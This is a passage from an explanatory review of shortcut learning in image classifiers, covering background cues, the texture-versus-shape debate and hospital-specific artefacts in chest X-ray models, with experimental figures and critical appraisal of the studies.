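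Hermann and colleagues generated data with a core feature that was right 90 per cent of the time and a spurious cue that they amplified by different amounts. When both were equally predictive, networks relied on the amplified cue. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was less predictive, and deeper networks did so more. In an image task, a ResNet-18 that had to classify by the colours of a circle and a square relied too much on whichever shape covered more pixels. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than birds, and when the researchers reduced the visible background in Waterbirds or removed its colour, accuracy rose on images where the bird and background suggested different labels.

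Linear classifiers showed little of this bias, unlike the two-weight example, probably because the classes in their training data overlap. No weights get every example right, so training settles on one best solution, and a cue that is three times as large gets a third of the weight. In the two-weight example the classes don't overlap, and the size of the cue matters early in training and in the long run.

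For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero, Hermann and colleagues derive a rule that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger $a\mu$, where $a$ is the amplification and $\mu$ grows with predictivity. By this rule, if a cue is right 85 per cent of the time and a core feature 90 per cent, the cue needs only 1.24 times the core feature's amplification for the network to become more sensitive to the cue. But the difference in sensitivity first appears in the ninth derivative, after several approximations, so the rule gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

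Availability is also hard to measure separately from a cue's correlation with the label in real data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a cue's measured availability rises with that correlation. In Waterbirds, the measure also misses a cue that the network learns after another one, partly because the large number of landbirds acts as another shortcut.

### Does the architecture matter?

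A cue that is easy for one network to learn may be hard for another. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to speech, where the effort of saying a word depends on the speaker's anatomy and previous language as well as the word's length. Their fully connected network used position as a shortcut to tell stars from moons. Position is harder to learn for a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

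Earlier work had traced much of the simplicity bias to ReLU, a common choice of activation function, the small nonlinear step inside each unit. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for new activation functions for each dataset. On shortcut tasks, different functions steered the same kind of network towards different image features. On ordinary classification of four datasets of small images, the new functions did almost no better than ReLU.

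The optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, also affects which cue a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares plain gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features at more even rates, on images of digits with one spurious pixel. Gradient descent did better than Muon when the pixel was faint, because it concentrated on the digit, but worse when the pixel was bright, because it concentrated on the pixel.

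Studies disagree on whether vision transformers are more robust to spurious correlations than convolutional networks. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (Ghosal, Ming and Li, 2022) found that transformers were more robust after pretraining on a large enough dataset, because they generalised better from the conflict examples. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025) found no such advantage when both kinds went through the same search for training settings, though newer designs did better than older ones. Settings can matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 34.4 per cent accuracy on one Waterbirds group, while Sagawa and colleagues reported 60.0 per cent for the worst group with the same architecture.

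Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, put a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels in a different place for each class and then tested on images without it. Convolutional networks lost the least accuracy and vision transformers the most, with fully connected networks in between. Accuracy fell further at higher learning rates. The patch matched the class in 100 per cent of training images, so no training example counted against using it. The cue was also a location, which suits a transformer that receives a code for every location. In the paper's results, transformers without those codes did nearly as well as the convolutional networks, although the abstract describes transformers as especially prone to the shortcut.

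None of this supports a general ranking. A large pretrained transformer may already have learned the core feature, while a small one trained from scratch on images with a patch has to learn that feature when the patch is easier to learn.

### When the simple rule is the right one

A bias towards simple rules is also a large part of why networks work at all. If test images resemble the training images, ignoring weaker features protects a network from fitting noise, and *Gradient Starvation* acknowledges that starvation can help in this way. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off in which relying on a spurious cue can lower error on data from the training distribution. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found, using CLIP models, that the best amount of bias differs between tasks.

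Spurious correlations may explain only some of the failures under distribution shift. *Feature contamination* (2024) argues that networks also learn features that have no correlation with the label, and that these make them fail on new data. In a case that looks similar, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points when all the test photographs were green. They traced the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and a difference between two colour channels, so a feature that looks uncorrelated with the label may sometimes be a spurious cue.

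More data can change which rule training favours. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the best rule is the one that minimises its own length plus the length of a list of corrections. Suppose a rule based on the ground is wrong for 5 per cent of images, so that recording its mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per image. A shape rule that is 10,000 bits longer but makes no mistakes gives a shorter total after about 35,000 images. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark moved from simple to complex features in the order predicted by this account. But if the ground rule is never wrong, there are no mistakes to record, and the shape rule's total remains longer however many images of the same kind are added.

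## Backgrounds, companion objects and watermarks in photographs

The most famous stories about classifiers that learned the background are not the best documented. One is probably a legend, and another involves a classifier that its makers biased on purpose. Less well-known experiments provide better evidence.

### The tank detector that learned the weather

In the usual version of the story, the US Army wants a neural network that can find camouflaged tanks. Researchers train it on photographs of woods with and without tanks, and it classifies the held-out photographs correctly. On a new set of pictures, it does no better than chance. Someone then notices that the photographer took the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to detect the weather.

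Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions of the tank story going back to the early 1990s and looked for a source. The citations lead back no further than the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published the story in 1992. The versions differ in almost every detail. They are set anywhere from the 1960s to the Gulf War, the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the cue the network supposedly learned is clouds, shadows or how the film was developed.

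In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. They mention no such failure in their 1964 paper, and their preliminary work already included a step that removed overall brightness. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

The story may have started with the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he recalled attending a talk on tank detection about half a century earlier and suggesting afterward that the network had only learned to distinguish bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had checked. Branwen thinks people who retold the story turned his suggestion into a finding. This origin is a guess, since only the subject and the rough date connect the talk Fredkin described to Kanal's project, but the case for calling the story a legend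 doesn't depend on that connection.

Something very similar did happen to the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose account Branwen quotes. Student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but an attribution map showed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich's account is first-hand but gives no figures.

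Branwen argues that a modern network is unlikely to learn average brightness, partly because training programs often brighten or darken photographs at random. That is reasonable for brightness, but these changes don't remove backgrounds such as grass and snow.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

The other popular example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. The classifier was real, but AI Futures' *An AI System Does Not Always Do as We Intended* warns against using it as a cautionary tale, because its makers chose the training data to produce the fault. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) write in *Why Should I Trust You?* that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally", to find out whether people would notice the fault.

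"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro et al., 2016) describes a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It was a simple linear classifier fitted to the output of an early layer of Inception, a convolutional network that Google had already trained. An early layer responds mostly to local colours and edges, so the classifier had little else to use. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

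The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Each saw ten predictions. The classifier was wrong about two of the photographs, one of a husky in snow and one of a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same photographs with an attribution map to explain each prediction, and answered the same questions again.

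| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no control group that simply looked at the photographs twice, so a second look may account for some of the change. The experiment is evidence about people who inspect a classifier. It doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces a classifier like this one, because an ordinary collection of photographs would contain some wolves without snow.

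### Sheep in empty fields, cows on beaches

In Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), Janelle Shane, a research scientist in optics, describes a fault that nobody introduced deliberately. Microsoft's commercial image-tagging service added the tag "sheep" to photographs of green hillsides that had no sheep in them, which Shane checked by zooming in. Sheep indoors were also labelled as cats, and sheep on a leash as dogs. For many of these examples, Shane used a different program, NeuralTalk2.

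Shane's example illustrates well how a background can act as a cue in both directions. Shane looked for funny mistakes and did not count how often the service was right, so the example is not a measurement.

The cow on the beach is a similar example. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with three photographs tagged by Clarifai, another commercial service. Clarifai tagged a cow in an alpine pasture with 99 per cent confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five tags for either of two pictures of cows by the sea. Other papers often cite this paper for the cows, although its experiment concerns wild animals in their ordinary surroundings.

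### The same species at a new camera

Camera traps are fixed cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving passes. One camera photographs the same rocks and bushes thousands of times, so a classifier can easily associate that view with the animals that pass there. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 classes such as coyote and bobcat. They trained an Inception network on pictures from ten cameras, then tested it on pictures taken by those cameras on other days and on pictures from nine cameras excluded from training.

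| Input | Error at familiar cameras (%) | Error at new cameras (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1 | 41.0 |
| Animal cropped out | 8.1 | 19.6 |

Cropping away the surroundings halved the gap in error between new and familiar cameras, from 22 points to 11, but the error at new cameras was still more than twice the error at familiar ones. Some of the remaining gap may come from background left in the crops, but the cameras also differ in type, angle and lighting. No animal was moved from one background to another, so the figures measure the effect of changing cameras, and the background is only part of that.

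Training on more pictures from the same cameras helped little. Accuracy on cropped images of animals at new cameras was 80.6 per cent with a quarter of the available training images, 83.0 per cent with half and 83.4 per cent with all of them. Detecting animals generalised to new cameras better than identifying them. A detector's mean average precision fell only from about 0.77 at the training cameras to 0.71 at new ones, and the difference nearly disappeared when the researchers used the short bursts of pictures that the cameras take.

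These results come from networks built before 2018, and practice has changed since. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) reports that wildlife projects now commonly run a general animal detector first and classify only the crop. Three recent classifiers that work this way were each right on about 90 per cent of 1,850 British photographs, taken from contributors whose pictures did not overlap with the training archive. An earlier study that Fergus cites found that accuracy fell from 95.6 to 68.7 per cent at unseen sites. A score at new sites alone doesn't show how large the gap is now, but at 90 per cent it can be no more than about 10 percentage points.

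The gap remains in *SatoyamaCT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026), where models did 16 to 27 points worse in one Japanese region, Wakayama, with each of four encoders. Training methods designed for such shifts did not remove the difference. These images are crops too, so the scenery behind the animal cannot easily explain all of it. Region is also confounded with recording method, since one of the three regions supplied photographs and the other two video.

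*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that the usual focus on making models work at new locations differs from what ecologists need, and studies long deployments instead. The background at a familiar camera also changes over time. Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days because splitting by date would have added changes in the vegetation and in which species were present.

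### Cutting objects out of their backgrounds

To measure the background's effect, researchers have to change the background while keeping the object. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. They traced each object's outline with the program GrabCut and pasted the object onto a background from another photograph. To make images with no object, they covered the object with repeated strips of its surroundings.

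The table shows the percentage accuracy of two ResNet-50 models, one trained on all thousand ImageNet classes and the other on only the nine. Random guessing would give 11.1 per cent.

| Test images | Thousand-class network | Nine-class network |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
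| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |

Replacing a background from the object's own class with one from a random class lowered accuracy by 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Both networks were about 20 points less accurate on random backgrounds than on the original photographs, but much of that drop comes from cutting and pasting the objects. Across all the networks tested, the drop from same-class to random-class backgrounds ranged from 6 to 22 points. Training on up to 16 times as many images of the same kind barely changed it.

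For 87.5 per cent of objects, Xiao and colleagues could find at least one background that made the nine-class network predict the background's class. This figure describes the worst case, because they searched for backgrounds that would cause the error. On random backgrounds, the network classified three in four images correctly.

They also report that the network depended on the background to classify about 35 per cent of images correctly. This figure includes every image that the network classified correctly in its original form but misclassified when the object was placed on a random background. Some of those errors may come from rough edges left by cutting out the object, so the true share is probably lower.

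Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally less affected by a change of background. Later results on the same test images are mixed:

- *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which introduces an encoder trained on images and text, reports 91.0 per cent on backgrounds from the right class and 79.8 on random ones, a difference of 11.3 points. The closest comparison from 2020 is the nine-class network's 14.3.
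- *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that transformers with the more advanced DINOv2 pretraining did worse than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. Its own model, which masks out the background before classifying, got the difference down to 2.4 points.

A better general-purpose encoder evidently does not remove the effect by itself.

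In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) varied how well objects fit their backgrounds. They erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with an image generator and inserted other objects. All 35 models, including CLIP and several vision transformers, did worse as the object became less related to the scene. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the worst-matched pairs than for the best-matched pairs.

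The mismatch was measured from the weights of trained classifiers. Measuring it by distances in a dictionary of word meanings gave a different curve. For a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with people's belongings or buildings, accuracy rose with the mismatch.

With the object erased, six representative models still named it correctly 13.3 per cent of the time on average, in a test with about a thousand classes. However, the filled-in area may itself have hinted at the missing object. Xiao and colleagues had avoided filling holes with a trained program because it might have learned to put an insect in a gap in a flower. Bersch and colleagues had people supervise the filling, which should catch an obvious insect but might miss a subtler hint.

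*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) has the most careful control for the effects of pasting. The study covers eight kinds of animal and vehicle, eight kinds of background and 40 ImageNet classifiers. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest assignment of objects to backgrounds, then tested the other half on new photographs. As the control, Li pasted each object back onto its own surroundings and excluded any test classifier whose number of correct answers, out of 800, changed by more than eight.

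The remaining 14 classifiers scored 50.3 per cent on average over random assignments and 43.7 per cent on the hardest one. Most of this difference came from aeroplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea. Without those objects and backgrounds, the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

In Li's figures, classifiers were 51 points less accurate on aeroplanes in front of buildings than on aeroplanes against plain grey, and 4 to 6 points less accurate on aeroplanes in front of clouds or sky. This suggests that the usual background did not help the classifiers find the aeroplane, but interfered far less than buildings did.

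### Bird feeders without birds

A hummingbird feeder is visible in 15 per cent of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one is visible in another 15 per cent. These feeders appear in no other class, so a feeder in a training photograph always indicates the hummingbird class, even though most hummingbird photographs don't show one.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all thousand ImageNet classes for such cues. They took the 2,048 weighted numbers that a ResNet-50 adds up to get a class score, and kept them separate. To these numbers, for the training photographs of one class, they applied principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most. The class score then splits into a contribution $\alpha_l$ from each component $l$:

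$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}$$

For hummingbirds, one component responded to the feeder. To see what a component responds to, the researchers started from a plain grey image and changed it to increase that component's contribution. This works only with a network trained to resist adversarial examples, since an ordinary one produces meaningless noise. If the resulting image showed a feeder and no bird, and the network still classified it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder alone was probably enough to trigger the label.

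One researcher spent about 13 hours looking at ten components per class and the training photographs that activated them most. After a second person checked the choices, 322 spurious cues in 230 classes remained.

Real photographs confirmed many of these spurious correlations. Four classifiers labelled pictures of feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala", although the pictures contained no hummingbirds, freight cars or koalas. Even a bee on a feeder was labelled "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees. Such errors barely lower accuracy on the ordinary test set, because it contains few feeders without birds. Jets of water, by contrast, cause errors in ordinary use, because they appear with both fireboats and fountains, and some fountains are misclassified as fireboats.

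Other researchers have found that image classifiers rely on similar cues, such as a player to predict "tennis racket", a copyright tag to predict "horse" and a watermark to predict "carton".

Neuhaus and colleagues then built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the cue but not the object. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random photograph of the object above a random photograph of the cue alone, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

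They also tried a repair that needs no retraining, which subtracts the contribution of each spurious component whenever it is positive:

$$\text{score}_{\text{fixed}}(x) = \text{score}(x) - \sum_{l\,\in\,\text{spurious}} \max(\alpha_l(x),\, 0)$$

| Model | Original | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used in the search | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet only | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L, larger ImageNet-21k first | 0.910 | 0.913 |
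| ViT-B, ImageNet only | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B, larger ImageNet-21k first | 0.917 | 0.925 |

The larger dataset, ImageNet-21k, helped more than the repair did, except for the network in which the researchers had found the cues. One likely reason is that ImageNet-21k has classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a picture of a feeder has its own correct label.

The scores are low partly because of how the photographs were selected. A photograph entered the test set only if at least two of four classifiers had got it wrong, and the ResNet-50 in the first row was one of the four. The scores are useful for comparing other models, but they don't measure the share of all feeder photographs that a classifier would mislabel.

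*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), by some of the same researchers, looked for such errors in three vision-language models from 2024. It tested them on 380 objects, including the 100 from Spurious ImageNet. Searching a web collection of billions of images, it found about 950,000 cases, summed over the three models, in which a model reported that an object was present but an object detector did not find it. In one group of pictures, a model mistook water cannons for fireboats, responding to the same cue as the older image classifiers. The total is not an error rate, because the search was designed to collect errors.

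## The dispute over texture and shape

Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about whether networks trained on ImageNet recognise a cat mainly by its fur or by its shape, and whether relying on the fur would be a fault. Fur is harder to call spurious than snow or a bird feeder because it is part of the animal.

### A cat in elephant skin

The idea grew out of work on noisy images. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, Robert Geirhos, then a graduate student in Tübingen, wanted to know why a slight change in the noise could fool a network when people hardly noticed it. Noise distorts an object's texture long before it hides the outline, so he and his colleagues suspected that networks depend on texture.

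Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first removed the texture from images. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on drawings of edges. But a network trained on photographs has never seen such pictures, so unfamiliarity alone might explain the failure. The researchers therefore made images in which texture and shape conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to cover a cat with elephant skin. A ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71 per cent probability. It labelled the repainted one "Indian elephant" with 64 per cent, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a swan.

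The full cue-conflict test has 1,280 such images in 16 categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks classified the same images. All four had already classified every object and every texture correctly on its own, so they could classify both categories that each image combined.

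An answer can match the shape, the texture or neither. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match one of the two:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

| | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

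The shape bias formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, and both people and networks gave many of those. Suppose one network classifies 200 of 1,000 images by shape and 600 by texture, while another classifies only 20 by shape and 60 by texture. Both have a shape bias of 25 per cent, although the second recognises almost nothing. Shape bias therefore measures a preference for shape over texture, not how well a network can recognise shapes.

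Baker and colleagues found something similar in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). They covered each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object and showed them to VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16. The network's first choice matched the shape for only five of the 40, and the correct shape label ranked 209th on average. The network seemed to depend more on shape for artefacts and more on texture for animals.

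### Networks that see only small patches

Separate support comes from BagNets, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 modified so that each of its features depends on a patch of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side. It cannot use the relation between an animal's head and its legs unless both fit within one patch. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, the smallest patch covers less than 0.2% of the area.

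Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets on ordinary ImageNet and on a repainted version, in which each photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting. Repainting keeps most of an object's overall shape, but the surface pattern no longer indicates the class. The table shows how often the right label was among a network's five best guesses. Each network was trained and tested on the same kind of image.

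| Patch size | Ordinary ImageNet (%) | Repainted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| 17 × 17 | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| 33 × 33 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| No limit (ResNet-50) | 92.9 | 79.0 |

A network can evidently achieve fairly high accuracy on ImageNet without relating distant parts of an object. An ordinary ResNet-50 doesn't necessarily work this way, but training on ImageNet does little to prevent it. A patch 33 pixels wide can contain more than texture, such as an eye or the rim of a wheel, so BagNets are better evidence for the importance of local detail than for texture in particular.

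### Training can change the preference

When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the repainted images, its shape bias rose from 22 to 81 per cent. The architecture was unchanged, so it does not force the network to prefer texture. However, the retrained network's top prediction was correct for only 60.2 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1 per cent for the standard network. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones raised this accuracy to 76.7 per cent.

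Less drastic changes to training also affect the preference for texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) traced this preference mainly to the training objective and to the way the training program alters its images. Blurring the images, for instance, which removes fine patterns but leaves large outlines, raised shape bias more than changing the architecture did. Other work has found shape information in the later layers of networks that do not consistently use it to classify, which resembles the simplicity bias seen with stacked digits and trucks.

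The network trained on repainted images was more robust than the standard one to almost every distortion except blurring, and Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to its use of shape. Later studies suggest that the repainting itself can improve robustness whether or not shape bias rises, and that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

### Removing one feature at a time

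The most direct challenge is in the title of Burgert, Stoll and colleagues' *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They have three objections to the way the cue-conflict images and the human test were made:

- The "texture" contains more than texture. For man-made objects it was often a picture of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles, and so it brought colours and pieces of outline with it.
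- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well, while the shape occupies only part of the image. A network that adds up local evidence from everywhere will receive more of it for the texture class.
- People answered by clicking on icons, which were themselves silhouettes and may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs in each of 16 categories. To damage overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the blocks. A 6 by 6 grid also damaged local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from a list of words rather than icons.

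A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when the filter reduced texture and 83 per cent with the coarse shuffle, but only 28 per cent with the fine one. With the fine shuffle, people kept 76 per cent, a ResNet-50 trained by a modern recipe kept 62 per cent, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65 per cent. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this dependence considerably. However, several other modern networks, including EfficientNet, remained strongly dependent on local shape.

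The comparison between 80 and 28 per cent is not entirely fair. By the researchers' own measurements, nearly the same filter left about 52 per cent of the texture in a photograph, whereas the fine shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape. The larger loss should be expected to reduce a network's performance more. Shuffling also creates blocks with broken edges, which were absent from the networks' training images, so unfamiliarity may affect the results here as it did in the silhouette test. In addition, most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. The study gives good reason to doubt that fine texture is indispensable, but these figures do not support the stronger claim that networks are "not biased towards texture".

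### How two sound tests can disagree

Even flawless versions of the two tests could give opposite results. A network might choose among 16 classes by adding up points, with 6 for the class that matches the texture, 4 for the class that matches the shape, and 0 for every other class. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 85 per cent for "elephant" and 12 per cent for "cat". The network picks the texture class every time the two conflict, so its shape bias is 0.

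If the fur pattern is completely removed from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still gets 4 points from the shape. That gives it a probability of 78 per cent, so the network still answers correctly. By the suppression test, this network does not depend on texture at all. Either cue is enough by itself, and texture determines the answer only when the two conflict. The tests give different results because the cue-conflict test measures which cue is stronger, while suppression measures whether the network can classify the image correctly without one of them.

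*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) points out that neither of these is the same as being good at shape. It instead tests networks on pairs of images built from the same patches, arranged to depict a different object in each image. A network gets credit only if it recognises both objects, and local texture cannot help it tell them apart because the patches are the same.

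*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) shows that a network's preference for shape can differ widely from its ability to recognise it. On conflict images whose only shape cue was an outer contour, five top-performing networks gave the shape answer 35 per cent of the time and the texture answer 27 per cent, a shape bias of 56 per cent, which is a slight preference for shape. People asked to name the shape were right 87 per cent of the time. The networks had no such instruction, but their shape and texture answers together made up only about 61 per cent of responses, so choosing texture over shape cannot explain the whole gap.

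Part of the dispute is also about what "shape" means. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), Baker and colleagues distinguish local contour features, such as the curve of a paw, from the global arrangement of an object's parts. They argue that networks clearly use local contours but seem to have no access to global shape. If so, a network can rely on shape in the local sense without using an object's overall outline. Burgert and colleagues' results partly fit this view. Their basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when nine large blocks of an image were shuffled, which can put a cat's head below its feet, but lost most of it when smaller blocks were shuffled, which broke up the head as well.

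### More than 200 networks and a silhouette

A study published in *iScience* on 17 September 2026 tested silhouettes on a much larger scale. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu J. He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, as Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur with no recognisable contour. Others were filled with many small objects, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline.

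No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions. The networks did worse than the people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Some mistakes were strange, and Rhein-Zeitung's report of the same name (2026) mentions that networks interpreted cats as a "crossword puzzle". Crossword puzzle is one of ImageNet's thousand classes, so at least some of the networks were probably ImageNet classifiers.

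The press accounts do not list the 200 networks or give the size of the gap between the best one and people. A gap of two points would support a very different conclusion from a gap of forty. It also matters whether the networks included any of the large vision-language models of 2026, since Burgert and colleagues found that models trained on images with text came closest to human behaviour. A quirk of one design is unlikely to explain a result across so many networks. Their number is weaker evidence about training data if most of them learned from similar photographs.

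The summary of Voss (2026), *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, calls the gap "structural, not fixable", but the article lists three remedies the researchers suggest: architectures that represent global shape explicitly, training on synthetic objects before adding texture, and a loss that penalises failures on shape-only images. Nobody has measured how much these would help, but testing existing networks could not show that they would fail.

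*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) makes a more careful case for a permanent limit. Kayyam, who works at the company BrainChip, argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which information runs only from input to output, will stay biased towards texture however much data they get. If "biased" refers to the cue-conflict test, the rise from 22 to 81 per cent in an unmodified ResNet-50 contradicts this. The argument is stronger if it refers to global shape, although there is some evidence against that too. Doshi (2025) reports that standard convolutional networks do not join separate pieces of edge into a long contour as people do, but can learn to after fine-tuning. Kayyam proposes new architectures as the solution, so the claim is not about machine vision in general.

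Santa Fe Institute's *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes in the same way humans do?* (2026) describes a study of models of three-dimensional shape in which building up the representation in a hierarchy was the critical factor in making the models behave more like people. None of these results amounts to human-level recognition of silhouettes, but they suggest that the gap with humans can be closed.

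### Is fur a spurious cue?

A cat's fur is a core feature because it is part of the cat, unlike the sofa the cat is lying on. The causal criterion seems to exclude fur, because a shaved cat is still a cat. But a cat that curls into a ball changes its outline and is still a cat, so the same reasoning would also exclude outline.

Stability is more useful here, and it depends on where the classifier will be used. Fur looks much the same in daylight photographs from any country, but it disappears in fog, at a distance and in a drawing. In some fields texture deserves more weight than shape. Burgert and colleagues found that models for satellite and aerial images rely on texture more than models for everyday photographs do, and a wheat field seen from above has no characteristic outline. They found that colour mattered most for medical images, and they cite a warning that pushing models towards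 shape in that field may do harm.

Texture becomes a spurious cue when it can belong to something other than the object being named. The spots on a leopard-print sofa, for example, belong to its cover. A network that labels the sofa "leopard" is relying on a pattern that held in nearly every photograph it was trained on. A detector makes a similar mistake when it treats the appearance of a chair in a mirror as proof that a chair is there. The image of a cat with elephant skin presents the same kind of conflict, though nobody will see such a cat outside a laboratory. A network that prefers texture on that image may still be able to recognise a cat in fog by its outline, an ability that the silhouette test measures.

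## Traces of scanners, hospitals and cameras

Networks can learn obvious cues, such as the grass behind a cow, but also cues that are easy to miss, such as a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, and even invisible ones, such as the faint pattern that a particular scanner leaves in the pixels. Many of the documented cases come from medicine, where hospitals differ in their equipment and in how ill their patients are.

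### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays. Of the 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2 per cent were labelled "pneumonia". The rate was 1.2 per cent among 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent among 3,807 from Indiana University's network. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff take to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The labels also differed, because the program that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

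The researchers trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), also used in Spurious ImageNet. Here the AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
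|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

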